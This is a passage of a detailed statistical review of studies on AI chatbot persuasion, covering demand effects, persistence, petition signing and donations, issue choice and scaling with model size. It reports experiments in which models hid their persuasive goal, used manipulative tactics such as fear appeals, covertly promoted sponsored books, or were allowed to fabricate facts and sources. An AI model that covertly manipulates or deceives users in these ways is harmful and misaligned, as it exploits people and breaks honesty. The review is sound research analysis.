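The warning-label experiment comes close to testing for demand effects, though it wasn't designed to. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that said their conversation partner was an AI. Others saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions, and said that the chatbot would not admit to persuading them. Both groups had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

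Ratings rose by 12.6 points without a card, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full disclosure. The full disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.2) compared with no card. The label alone made no detectable difference, probably because participants already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. Afterwards, 98–99% of participants in every group said they had been.

If participants were just giving the answer they thought was wanted, telling them which answer the chatbot was meant to elicit should have raised their ratings further or made no difference. Instead, ratings rose only half as much as without the disclosure. Participants who saw the disclosure also reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, which fits the idea that they resisted.

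The experiment doesn't rule out demand effects, however. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, but participants may have thought the researchers had a different one. The survey presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign, so a helpful participant who saw a prominent warning about that campaign could reasonably have guessed that she was supposed to resist. Some of the 6.8-point reduction might then be a demand effect in the opposite direction. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they can't tell which pieces mattered.

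The experiment also doesn't show that the remaining 6.3 points reflect real changes of mind. People who read the warning could still have been polite to the chatbot, and there was no control group to show how much ratings change when nobody tries to persuade people.

A better test would borrow Mummolo and Peterson's method. Researchers would tell one random group that they expect the chatbot to change people's minds and another that they expect people to resist, without saying anything else about the chatbot. If the two groups' ratings barely differed, demand (participants giving the answers they think researchers want) could account for little of the effect. Repeating the test with a weak and a strong model would show whether demand changes the measured difference in persuasiveness between them.

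The disclosure result also matters for the scaling curve, even if demand plays no part. In the *Science* experiments, the models had instructions to hide their goal, so the curve describes persuasion by chatbots that don't disclose their purpose. If disclosure halved every model's effect, it would also halve the slope, to about 0.8 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If it reduced every model's effect by the same number of points, the slope would stay at 1.59 pp. The disclosure experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

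### What is left after a month, and after ten

Three of the studies contacted participants again to ask for their opinions.

| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *Science* experiments | one month | 36% and 42% (two sets of conversations) |
| AI, US election study | 41 days on average | about a third |
| AI, contest with expert humans | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
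| Humans, contest with expert humans | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

In the last of these, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back in September 2026, and 2,782 people, about 69% of the participants in the attitude experiments, rated their issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked with AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with humans. A separate experiment had found an effect on charitable donations, which was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

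Most of the fading probably happens early. If an effect lost about 60% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The 14% estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of its interval, about 3%, is higher than that. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

Some changes seem to last much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the drop in belief was just as large two months later. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may have little reason to go back to it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about a tax or a rail subsidy.

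A shift in attitudes that lasts for months is good evidence that the effect isn't entirely a demand effect. Participants who were only trying to please the researchers would have to remember months later which side the chatbot had taken, and still want to please them. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument and add that inattentive answers wouldn't produce lasting differences either.

People may remember their second rating. Someone who moved her slider to 60 to be polite might put 60 again later to be consistent, so a demand effect would persist as a consistency effect. That is conceivable after a month but seems far-fetched after ten months, when few people would remember their rating.

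However, persistence is evidence of a real change of mind only for the part of the effect that persists. After five to ten months, 1.9 of the original 12.9 percentage points remained. The other 11 could have been genuine persuasion that wore off, as changes of opinion often do, or brief agreement, or politeness. A follow-up can't distinguish these, because all of them would have disappeared by then. The drop therefore doesn't show that the lost 11 points were fake, but a campaign couldn't count on the full immediate effect lasting until an election months away.

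### Rankings can change later

The model with the larger immediate effect on attitudes may not have the larger effect months later. For example, if one model shifts attitudes by 12 percentage points and 20% of that effect lasts, while another shifts them by 9 points and 40% lasts, the second model has the larger remaining effect, at 3.6 points compared with 2.4. This could happen if the first model makes many claims that people soon forget and the second makes one argument that they remember.

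Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than that of the expert humans it competed with. Earlier research suggests that attitudes fade faster when people haven't examined the arguments closely, and the AI's long, rapid messages gave them little opportunity to do so. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. In the same group of people, its lead was 5.6 pp right after the conversations and 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) at follow-up.

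That result is about AI and humans, and it doesn't show whether a ranking of AI models would hold up. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated persistence only for GPT-4o, so there is no scaling curve for opinions a month later. Their 36% and 42% are also averages over all the prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the information prompt's advantage remained by then.

Measuring a scaling curve after a delay would take many more participants, because the gaps between models shrink along with the effects while people's answers vary as much as before. If 40% of every effect remains, a tenfold increase in compute raises the effect by about 0.64 pp instead of 1.59 pp. Measuring that gap with a margin of error of the same size would take about 6,500 people per model, assuming the unexplained standard deviation of 18.5 used earlier. If only 14% remains, the gap is about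 0.22 pp, and the experiment would need more than 50,000 people per model. Both figures are too low, since many participants won't come back and a first rating predicts somebody's opinion less well as the months pass.

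## Do the conversations that shift attitudes also change behaviour?

Many people agree with a cause but never act on it, so a change on an attitude scale doesn't show that behaviour will change. In the largest experiments that measured actions, talking with an AI led many more people to sign petitions and give money. But a prompt that was among the best at changing opinions was the worst of eight at getting signatures, so attitude results may be a poor guide to behaviour.

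### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each used eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, and six appeared in both. Their topics included nuclear weapons, facial recognition, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to sign, in conversations that averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

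After the chat, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open a signing page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click the button. The researchers counted only people who finished every step. This is a stricter test than a slider, because someone who says yes out of politeness can still stop before giving an email address.

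The table shows the differences between people who talked with the persuasive AI and a control group that chatted about a neutral subject. Percentage points (pp) are differences between two percentages.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Let the organisation have the charity money, rather than an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
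| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (100 at most) | +2.3 | not measured |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition, but the effects on signing persisted whichever single petition they left out.

The effect on signing was larger in the second experiment, where the researchers used prompts designed to get people to act. But the effect also rose, from about 12 to 16.2 pp, for a prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to give information about the issue. The newer models or the two new petitions may therefore have contributed.

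These effects are large compared with the changes in attitude. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. In the *Science* experiments, the average effect of 9.4 percentage points would be nearly 0.4 standard deviations if ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

Part of the effect on signing may come just from discussing the petition and being asked to sign it, since neither happened in the control group before the survey offered the petition. A fourth group that received only a plain request, such as a one-line reminder or a short message from the organisation, would show how much a persuasive conversation adds.

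Politeness poses a different problem for behaviour than for attitudes, because a person who signs to please the chatbot has still signed, and the organisation still has her email address. It is still unclear whether she would have signed outside a paid survey.

### Two correlations near zero

In both experiments, the versions of the AI with larger effects on attitudes did not reliably have larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models with three types of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight versions in the second (one for each persuasion strategy). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that findings about attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

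That warning is sensible, but correlations based on so few versions are very imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *k* versions comes from converting it to another scale,

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*k* − 3) and converting back. The first correlation has an interval from −0.47 to 0.55, and the second from −0.60 to 0.79. A correlation of 0.5 would fit comfortably within both. The calculation also treats the versions as independent, although the 15 in the first experiment share five models and three types of prompt, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

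Noise also tends to pull correlations towards zero. Each effect is an estimate from a limited number of people, and the observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(*A* × *S*)

where *A* and *S* are the shares of the variation in attitude effects and signing effects that are real rather than chance.

In the second experiment, a test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. *S* is therefore about 1 − 7/22.4, or 0.69. If the attitude effects had no noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.42.

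Noise is a bigger problem in the first experiment, where each version had only about 430 people. If about half of them signed, the margin of error on one version's signing rate was nearly 5 pp. Suppose the true effects of the 15 versions typically differed from their average by 1.5 pp (an invented figure). *S* would then be about 0.28, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.26. Because the same people supplied both measures, the two could share some noise, which could raise the correlation, but this probably matters less.

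The experiments therefore found no sign that attitude effects predict signing effects, but they couldn't have ruled out a fairly strong relation. Showing that the two are independent would require many more versions of the AI, with larger differences between them.

### Facts change opinions more than they produce signatures

The prompts provide better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random and compared them directly. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, and a set of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts raised it by 0.07. They increased signing by about 12 and 13 percentage points, respectively. So the prompt with nearly three times the effect on attitudes did not produce more signatures.

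The second experiment compared eight strategies from research on persuasion. In one, the model helped the participant plan exactly when, where and how to act. In another, it asked her to agree to a series of increasingly specific commitments. In a third, it pointed out that she might regret doing nothing. A combined prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose among them during the conversation.

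The combined prompt raised signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points (pp), followed by planning (21.2 pp) and gradual commitment (20.6 pp). The information prompt raised it the least, by 16.2 pp, although it was again among the best at changing attitudes. The other seven strategies averaged about 20 pp, which is 4 pp more than the information prompt, with a margin of error of up to 3.3 pp on the difference. The information prompt was probably somewhat worse than the others at increasing signing, but it still produced about four fifths of their effect.

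Across versions of the AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Noise can't easily explain this difference in the second experiment. If the ratings had been as closely related to signing as to attitudes, the noise calculated above would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.7, which is still above the upper end of the interval around −0.16 (about 0.6).

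Information may still lead people to act. The prompt told the model to give facts about the issue, such as how nuclear weapons threaten people. Facts about what a signature or donation achieves might work differently, and the donation experiment below relied on them.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

In exploratory analyses of both petition experiments, the effects on attitudes appeared mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effects on signing appeared mostly among those who did. The researchers compare this to the distinction in politics between persuasion, which wins people over, and mobilisation, which gets those who already agree to act.

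This could keep effects on attitudes from correlating with effects on behaviour. For example, half the people in an audience might support a petition. One chatbot moves the non-supporters one step up a seven-point scale and gets an extra 10% of supporters to sign. Another moves the non-supporters only 0.4 steps but gets an extra 30% of supporters to sign. If nothing else changes, the first chatbot has the larger average effect on attitudes (0.5 steps, compared with 0.2), but the second has the larger effect on signing (15 percentage points, compared with 5).

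The researchers suggest that persuasion and mobilisation work through different mechanisms, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Signing requires more enthusiasm than most people have, and supporters are closer to having enough. A conversation that makes everyone slightly keener will therefore produce signatures mainly from supporters, while an opponent's attitude may shift considerably without making them want to sign. The information prompt could also do badly on signatures because it mostly shifts the attitudes of opponents. Comparing the prompts among supporters alone would better test whether getting people to act requires different arguments from changing their attitudes.

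A vaccination study found what looks like mobilisation outside a paid survey. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in China to either two weeks of access to a chatbot or the usual vaccine promotion. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls at these schools. The vaccine protects against the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and most families have to pay for it themselves.

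In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of the difference came from bookings, since only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine. Parents with the chatbot also scored higher on knowledge, and 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6%. But the chatbot had no detectable effect on how willing parents were to vaccinate their daughters, so an experiment that measured only willingness would have missed the other effects. More than 70% of parents had been willing before the trial began, so the chatbot could prompt many of them to act without changing their minds.

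### A pound for Save the Children

In their contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, or with an AI about a non-political subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers prompted Claude to explain what individual donations achieve for the charity.

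The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pp of the bonus (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6). The AI did better than the canvassers partly because more people gave something (6.0 pp more) and partly because those who gave donated more (12.9 pp more). The gift sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the AI may have persuaded different people to donate.

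About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. People who had talked with the AI no longer differed detectably from those who had talked with canvassers (1.4 pp, from −2.2 to 5.0), and neither group differed detectably from the control group. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters less for a single gift than for attitudes, since the charity keeps money it has already received, but it matters more to a charity that depends on monthly donations.

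The donation experiment used a single AI model with a single prompt, so it can't show which strategy worked. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven strategies the survey asked about. The gaps were largest for helping participants plan and getting them to commit, but neither was the strategy in the prompt. People who felt persuaded may just have rated their partner highly on everything.

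In a separate experiment, AI also changed attitudes more than the firm's canvassers did. Attitudes and behaviour also agreed in a study of short written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments in which about 1,300 people in total read posts written by GPT-4.5 or humans, then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. The AI's posts raised slightly more money and were rated more persuasive. Attitudes may therefore be a reasonable guide to behaviour when one persuader is much better than another, but a poor guide for choosing among prompts that all work fairly well.

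### Beliefs and actions in other settings

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared actions across subjects. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting, so the results show the AI's effect beyond that of ordinary persuasive text.

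Some participants talked with a version of the AI that had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others talked with a version that had a side to argue for but no such instructions. On public policy and investments, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did. On health, the manipulative version won over more opponents than the cards, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. Actions didn't follow a single pattern either:

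| Subject | Willing to take a first step | Willing to give up or risk money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | more likely to want to sign a petition | no detectable difference in donating |
| Investments | no detectable difference in asking for an adviser | more likely to invest a bonus |
| Health supplements | no detectable difference in asking for an adviser | no detectable difference in paying for a trial |

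The lack of an effect on policy donations doesn't contradict the Save the Children result. The organisations were fictitious, the conversation promoted a policy rather than a donation, and the cards may also have raised giving.

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a selection in which a random fifth were marked as sponsored. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that put them first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them. The instructions to persuade therefore had a much larger effect than the conversational format.

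Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. About a third kept the book, and this share did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, reasoning that people would readily give up a book they had been pushed into choosing. But most participants gave up a book priced at $2.99 or more for a dollar, so many of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. Steering a choice between unfamiliar novels is probably easier than changing a choice that matters to someone.

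### Model size and accuracy when the goal is action

None of these studies fitted a scaling curve for behaviour. The petition experiments used only leading models, which had broadly similar effects, so they provide little evidence about how much less effective a smaller model would be at changing behaviour. The five models in the shopping study didn't differ significantly either, but each had only about 80 people per condition, so the study could easily have missed a gap of less than 15 percentage points between two of them.

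Measuring how signing changes with a model's compute would require a very large experiment, because a yes/no outcome is noisier than an average of sliders. When half of people sign, the standard deviation is 50 points, compared with the 18.5 assumed earlier for adjusted attitude ratings. Measuring a gap of 1.59 pp (the attitude gain from ten times the compute) with a margin of error of ±1.59 pp would take about 7,600 people per model, instead of about 1,000 for attitudes. The slope for signing could be steeper or flatter than the slope for attitudes.

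The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may also be weaker when the goal is action. A campaign that wants signatures has less reason to use the information prompt, which lowered accuracy in the *Science* experiments. Helping supporters make a plan works at least as well and may require fewer factual claims. The petition experiments measured signing, giving and attitudes but not accuracy, so this is a guess. A campaign that uses the information prompt anyway will still get many signatures, but its messages may contain more errors.

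Checking accuracy may also miss how an AI influences a choice. In the shopping study, the chatbots described sponsored books in less analytical language than other books and rarely invented facts. The techniques most strongly associated with success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. The models chose these techniques themselves, so the association doesn't prove that the techniques caused the success. But a chatbot could use both and still pass a fact-check, because neither requires a false claim.

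### Small actions, paid attention and few causes

Signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving money already in the bank. Voting takes more effort and happens long after most conversations. David Rand, who co-wrote the election study, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

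Habits may be harder to change than single decisions. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted abusive comments to talk with a chatbot without pay. About 12% (893 people) agreed. Some reflected on their behaviour and said they wanted to change, but the chatbots had no significant effect on abusive posting over the following month. The study began in 2023 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users sent three or fewer messages in half of the conversations. A newer model might do better with people who stay longer.

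The amount of attention people give an AI matters for attitudes too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The first chatbot's stealth and its lack of chances to argue could both have reduced its effect, but the result suggests that a campaign can't expect occasional remarks to shift attitudes as much as conversations in survey experiments do.

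Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but it's weaker evidence against small effects, because outsiders would struggle to notice if a chatbot had won a campaign a few thousand extra signatures.

The range of causes is also narrow. The two petition experiments covered ten petitions in total, and the donation experiment covered one well-known children's charity. Organisations had chosen these causes expecting the public to support them. A chatbot may mobilise far fewer people for a cause that most of its audience dislikes.

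## How much does the choice of issue decide the result?

How far people's opinions move depends heavily on the issue. In the static-message study, persuasive effects varied more than twice as much between issues as between models of the same size (standard deviations of 2.32 and 0.98 percentage points). An ordinary model tested on an issue where opinions shift easily can therefore look more persuasive than a better model tested on a US presidential race.

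### Salience and three properties that come with it

Researchers often say that AI persuades better on low-salience issues, meaning those that are less prominent in public debate and that people have thought about less. On more salient issues, party polarisation (how far apart supporters of different parties are) also tends to be higher, and people tend to have stronger opinions and know more about the subject. Each of these differences could affect persuasion for its own reason.

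Salience matters because people have already heard many of the arguments. Suppose a person's rating is the average of all the arguments she remembers, each scored from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). She starts with 10 arguments that average 40, and a chatbot adds five that score 100. Her new rating is

(10 × 40 + 5 × 100) / 15 = 60

which is a rise of 20 points. If she had started with 100 arguments averaging 40, the same five would have raised her rating by only about 3 points.

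Party polarisation doesn't depend on how many arguments people have heard. A party can give its supporters an answer on a subject they have never considered, and changing that answer may feel disloyal. A strong opinion can also rest on very few arguments. Somebody whose brother died of an overdose may refuse to change their mind about drug laws without having followed the debate.

Knowing a subject well could make people harder or easier to persuade. They can spot false claims and have counterarguments ready, but they can also follow technical arguments that others can't. In their replies to the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues report that effects were consistently smaller among politically involved people. Such people probably know more and also hold firmer opinions, so we can't tell from this result whether their knowledge or their firmer opinions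 explain the smaller effects.

### How researchers picked their issues

For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic chose topics on which it expected people's views to be less settled. The 28 topics included online content moderation, AI-generated content and ethical guidelines for space exploration, with one claim on each side of every topic. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Most people either kept their rating or raised it by one point. Within each of two classes of Claude models, every new generation was more persuasive than the last. Arguments by the most persuasive model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those by human writers.

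Anthropic included no divisive issues for comparison, so the experiment couldn't test the idea behind its choice of issues. In the control condition, some people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This shows that people don't agree with everything they read. But people are about as sure of the freezing point of water as they are of anything, so the control doesn't show whether ratings of an unfamiliar claim about space ethics would drift between two answers even without an argument.

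Other researchers chose harder subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* examined polarised policies because they are important to society, and Argyle and colleagues used two issues that divide Americans.

For the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten US issues from earlier work by Tappin and colleagues, which had shown that short messages could shift opinions on those issues. The issues included work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), solitary confinement for juveniles and abolishing the electoral college. The researchers also chose only issues on which both Democrats and Republicans held moderate views on average, so that ratings had room to change.

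These are sensible choices for comparing models, since an issue on which nobody's opinion changes can't show which model is better. But they probably make the average effect of 5.77 pp larger than it would be on ten issues drawn at random. A party's average can also be moderate when its supporters' views are not. For example, the average is 50 if half the supporters are at 10 and half are at 90.

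The *Science* experiments began with ten UK policy positions from YouGov polls, which Hackenburg and colleagues again chose partly for their moderate public support. For the later conversations, they built a much bigger set:

- They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website, and GPT-4o cut these to 384.
- GPT-4o also wrote 360 positions, four for each of six sub-topics in 15 policy areas.
- The researchers read through all 744 and removed unclear or unsuitable ones, which left 697.

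The original ten issues bring the total to 707. Participants got an issue at random, so the average doesn't depend on a few favourite issues. But GPT-4o was instructed to drop any YouGov topic about an individual, so opinions of politicians, which may be among the hardest to change, were largely missing.

The scaling curve for dialogues also relies more on the first ten positions than readers might expect from a total of 707. Ten of the twelve estimates for open models come from conversations about those ten positions, while the largest commercial models, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were tested only on the larger set. The researchers adjusted for average differences between the studies, but that doesn't correct the curve if model size matters more on some issues than on others.

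"Low-salience" has no fixed meaning across these studies because none of them measured all four properties. For most people, space ethics is obscure, has no party line and inspires no strong feelings. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested persuasion in 2024 on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The measure got far less attention than the presidential race, but 308 of the 501 participants (61%) already held strong opinions on it, starting below 20 or above 80 on a 100-point scale of support.

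### Three points in the United States, ten in Canada

Lin and colleagues provide the most striking contrast between topics. In their US, Canadian and Polish election experiments, participants first named the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the chatbot then argued for its assigned candidate on that issue over three rounds. (Half of the US participants named a personal quality instead, such as integrity.) These experiments had no neutral control group. The main result is the gap, on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates.

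| Subject | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian party leaders | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential candidates | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics measure, people who started between 20 and 80 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The gap adds the effects of two chatbots moving opinion in opposite directions, so the average effect of one chatbot is half as large. That is about 1.4 points in the US, 5 in Canada and Poland, and 11 among people without strong views on psychedelics. The gap of "about 10" in Canada and Poland isn't comparable to the 9.4 pp average in the *Science* experiments, which compares one persuader with a control group.

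Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarise the effects as 2–3 points for the US candidates and double digits for the Massachusetts ballot measure. Both summaries are fair, but they come from different groups. In the ballot measure experiment, people with strong opinions talked with either an opposing chatbot or a neutral one. In the US candidate experiment, about half of participants talked with a chatbot that supported the candidate they already preferred.

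The contrast is smaller when we compare only people who faced an opposing chatbot. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In Massachusetts, strong opponents of legalising psychedelics moved 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) relative to the neutral chat, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The shift among supporters isn't clearly larger than the shift among Trump voters, even though people had heard far less about psychedelics than about Trump.

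The chatbots also had different tasks. In Massachusetts, the chatbot argued about the exact question participants later answered. A chatbot that discusses immigration with a US voter may change her mind on immigration and still hardly affect her choice of president, which depends on many other things. Among strong opponents in Massachusetts, the effect shrank as the question moved further from the chatbot's argument. Support for legalising psychedelics in general rose by 17.2 points and support for legalising drugs by 7.6, while support for legalising cannabis didn't detectably change (−1.3 points, interval −7.1 to 4.5).

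This difference in task can't explain why Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans, since all three groups rated candidates. Part of the explanation is that only the US experiment included conversations about personal qualities, which were less persuasive. The researchers' regression implies a US effect of about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 1.9 for those about personality. If we count only the policy conversations, the Canadian effect is 2.6 times the American one instead of 3.5 times.

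Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so further facts made little difference. That is plausible and fits the arithmetic of 10 and 100 arguments. But one referee pointed to polarisation instead, and asked whether effects differ between two-party and multi-party systems. Opinions were firmer in the US, where a statistical model based mainly on people's first ratings explained 94% of the variation in their second ratings, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland. Any of prior exposure, party loyalty or strong opinions would produce that result.

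The experiments also differed in country, recruitment and the models used, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of salience. Comparing topics within one country doesn't solve the problem either, because participants picked their own topics. If conversations about healthcare are more persuasive than those about abortion, the reason could be the subject or the kind of person who cares most about it. Lin and colleagues recommend that future studies assign topics at random.

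A more direct test would change only how familiar people are with an issue. Researchers could pick an obscure policy and have a random half of participants read the main arguments on both sides a few days before the chat. If the chatbot persuaded those people less, prior exposure would be the cause. The *Science* experiments could also help, since they measured many participants' political knowledge, how confident they were in their attitude and how important they considered the issue. With 697 issues, researchers should be able to estimate how much each of these matters when the others are equal.

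### Slopes differ between issues too

The issue also affects how much more persuasive a larger model is. In the static-message study, the slope of the scaling curve averaged 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp across issues. This equals an average gain of 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.0 pp. If the gains follow a bell curve, they fall between 0.9 and 4.9 pp on about two-thirds of issues, and larger models are no more persuasive than smaller ones on about 7% of issues.

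Results ranged from a small average effect and a nearly flat curve on affirmative action to a much larger effect and a steeper curve on privatising veterans' healthcare. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people tend to be more open to persuasion on less salient issues, but these two issues probably also differ in how polarised they are and how strongly people feel about them.

With such a large spread, ten issues aren't many. The variation between issues alone gives the average slope a margin of error of about

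1.96 × 0.87 / √10 ≈ 0.54 pp

and the total margin that the researchers report is 0.61 pp. Most of the uncertainty about the static curve therefore comes from the small number of issues. Another 25,000 participants answering questions about the same ten would hardly have narrowed it.

The published interval for the dialogue curve is probably too narrow for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over issues before fitting the line, so the interval around the open models' slope (1.83 pp, give or take about 0.4) doesn't allow for a different choice of issues. If slopes vary across issues by the same proportion as they did for static messages, having only ten issues would alone create a margin of about 0.8 pp. The gain from model size would still be clearly above zero, but a new set of issues could easily produce a slope of 1.2 or 2.4.

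### A smaller gain can be the same proportion

Suppose a model's effect is 8 pp on one issue and 4 pp on another, and doubling its size adds 1 pp to the first and 0.5 pp to the second. The gain is twice as large on the first issue in percentage points, but the model becomes 12.5% more persuasive on both. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that gains are proportional in this way and leave it to future research.

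Their published estimates allow a rough check. If the gain from size were always the same proportion of the effect, slopes would vary across issues by

(1.26 / 5.77) × 2.32 ≈ 0.51 pp

and every issue with a larger average effect would have a steeper slope, for a correlation of 1. The estimated variation is 0.87 pp (0.52 to 1.56), and the correlation is 0.35 (−0.43 to 0.86). Slopes therefore seem to vary for other reasons too, although ten issues are too few to be confident, and the 2.32 in the calculation is itself uncertain.

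A better model can make a larger absolute gain on one issue and a larger relative gain on another. In the earlier example of a person who averages her arguments, a better model might supply ten good arguments instead of five. The effect would then grow by half on the unfamiliar issue, from 20 points to 30, and nearly double on the familiar one, from 2.9 points to 5.5.

A campaign should look at the gain in points, because it wants to know how many more people a larger model would win over. The proportional gain is often more informative for judging whether larger models are more persuasive, since a small difference in points between models may only mean that hardly anything changes people's minds on that issue.

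Studies can also easily miss a small gain from model size. If the gain is proportional to an issue's average effect, then on an issue where that effect is 2 pp, the gain would be about a third as large as the average gain in the static-message study, and detecting it would take about eight times as many people. A study of a contentious issue that finds no difference between a small model and a large one may have had too few participants to detect one.

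### Obscure subjects could make the trade-off worse

The choice of issue could also change how much a persuasive prompt reduces a model's accuracy. On a widely covered subject, the model has learned from many accounts of the facts and participants already know some of those facts, so asking the model to give more information may add few errors and little persuasion. On an obscure subject, the model is more likely to get details wrong, and participants have more to learn and are less likely to notice mistakes.

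In the *Science* experiments, the researchers assigned issues and prompts independently, so differences between issues can't create the trade-off by themselves, but they can determine its size. Suppose the information prompt lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on familiar issues and 20 on obscure ones. A study would then find an average loss of 6.5 points if a quarter of its issues were obscure, and 15.5 points if three-quarters were.

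Two earlier results fit this idea. Accuracy varied widely across the issues Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied, and the information prompt had no overall benefit on the two familiar issues Chen, Kalla and Le studied. Neither study compared how much the prompt reduced accuracy on familiar versus obscure issues.

In Anthropic's experiment, the most persuasive prompt overall let the model make up facts, statistics and sources, whereas in the *Science* experiments, telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. This difference could be a worrying sign that people are easier to fool about emerging subjects, because they have little to check a claim against. But the studies also differed in format, models and prompts, and Anthropic's prompt allowed the model to invent things without requiring it to.

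Obscure subjects may also produce more borderline scores of 50, which count as inaccurate. Part of any extra inaccuracy on those subjects could therefore reflect missing evidence rather than false claims.

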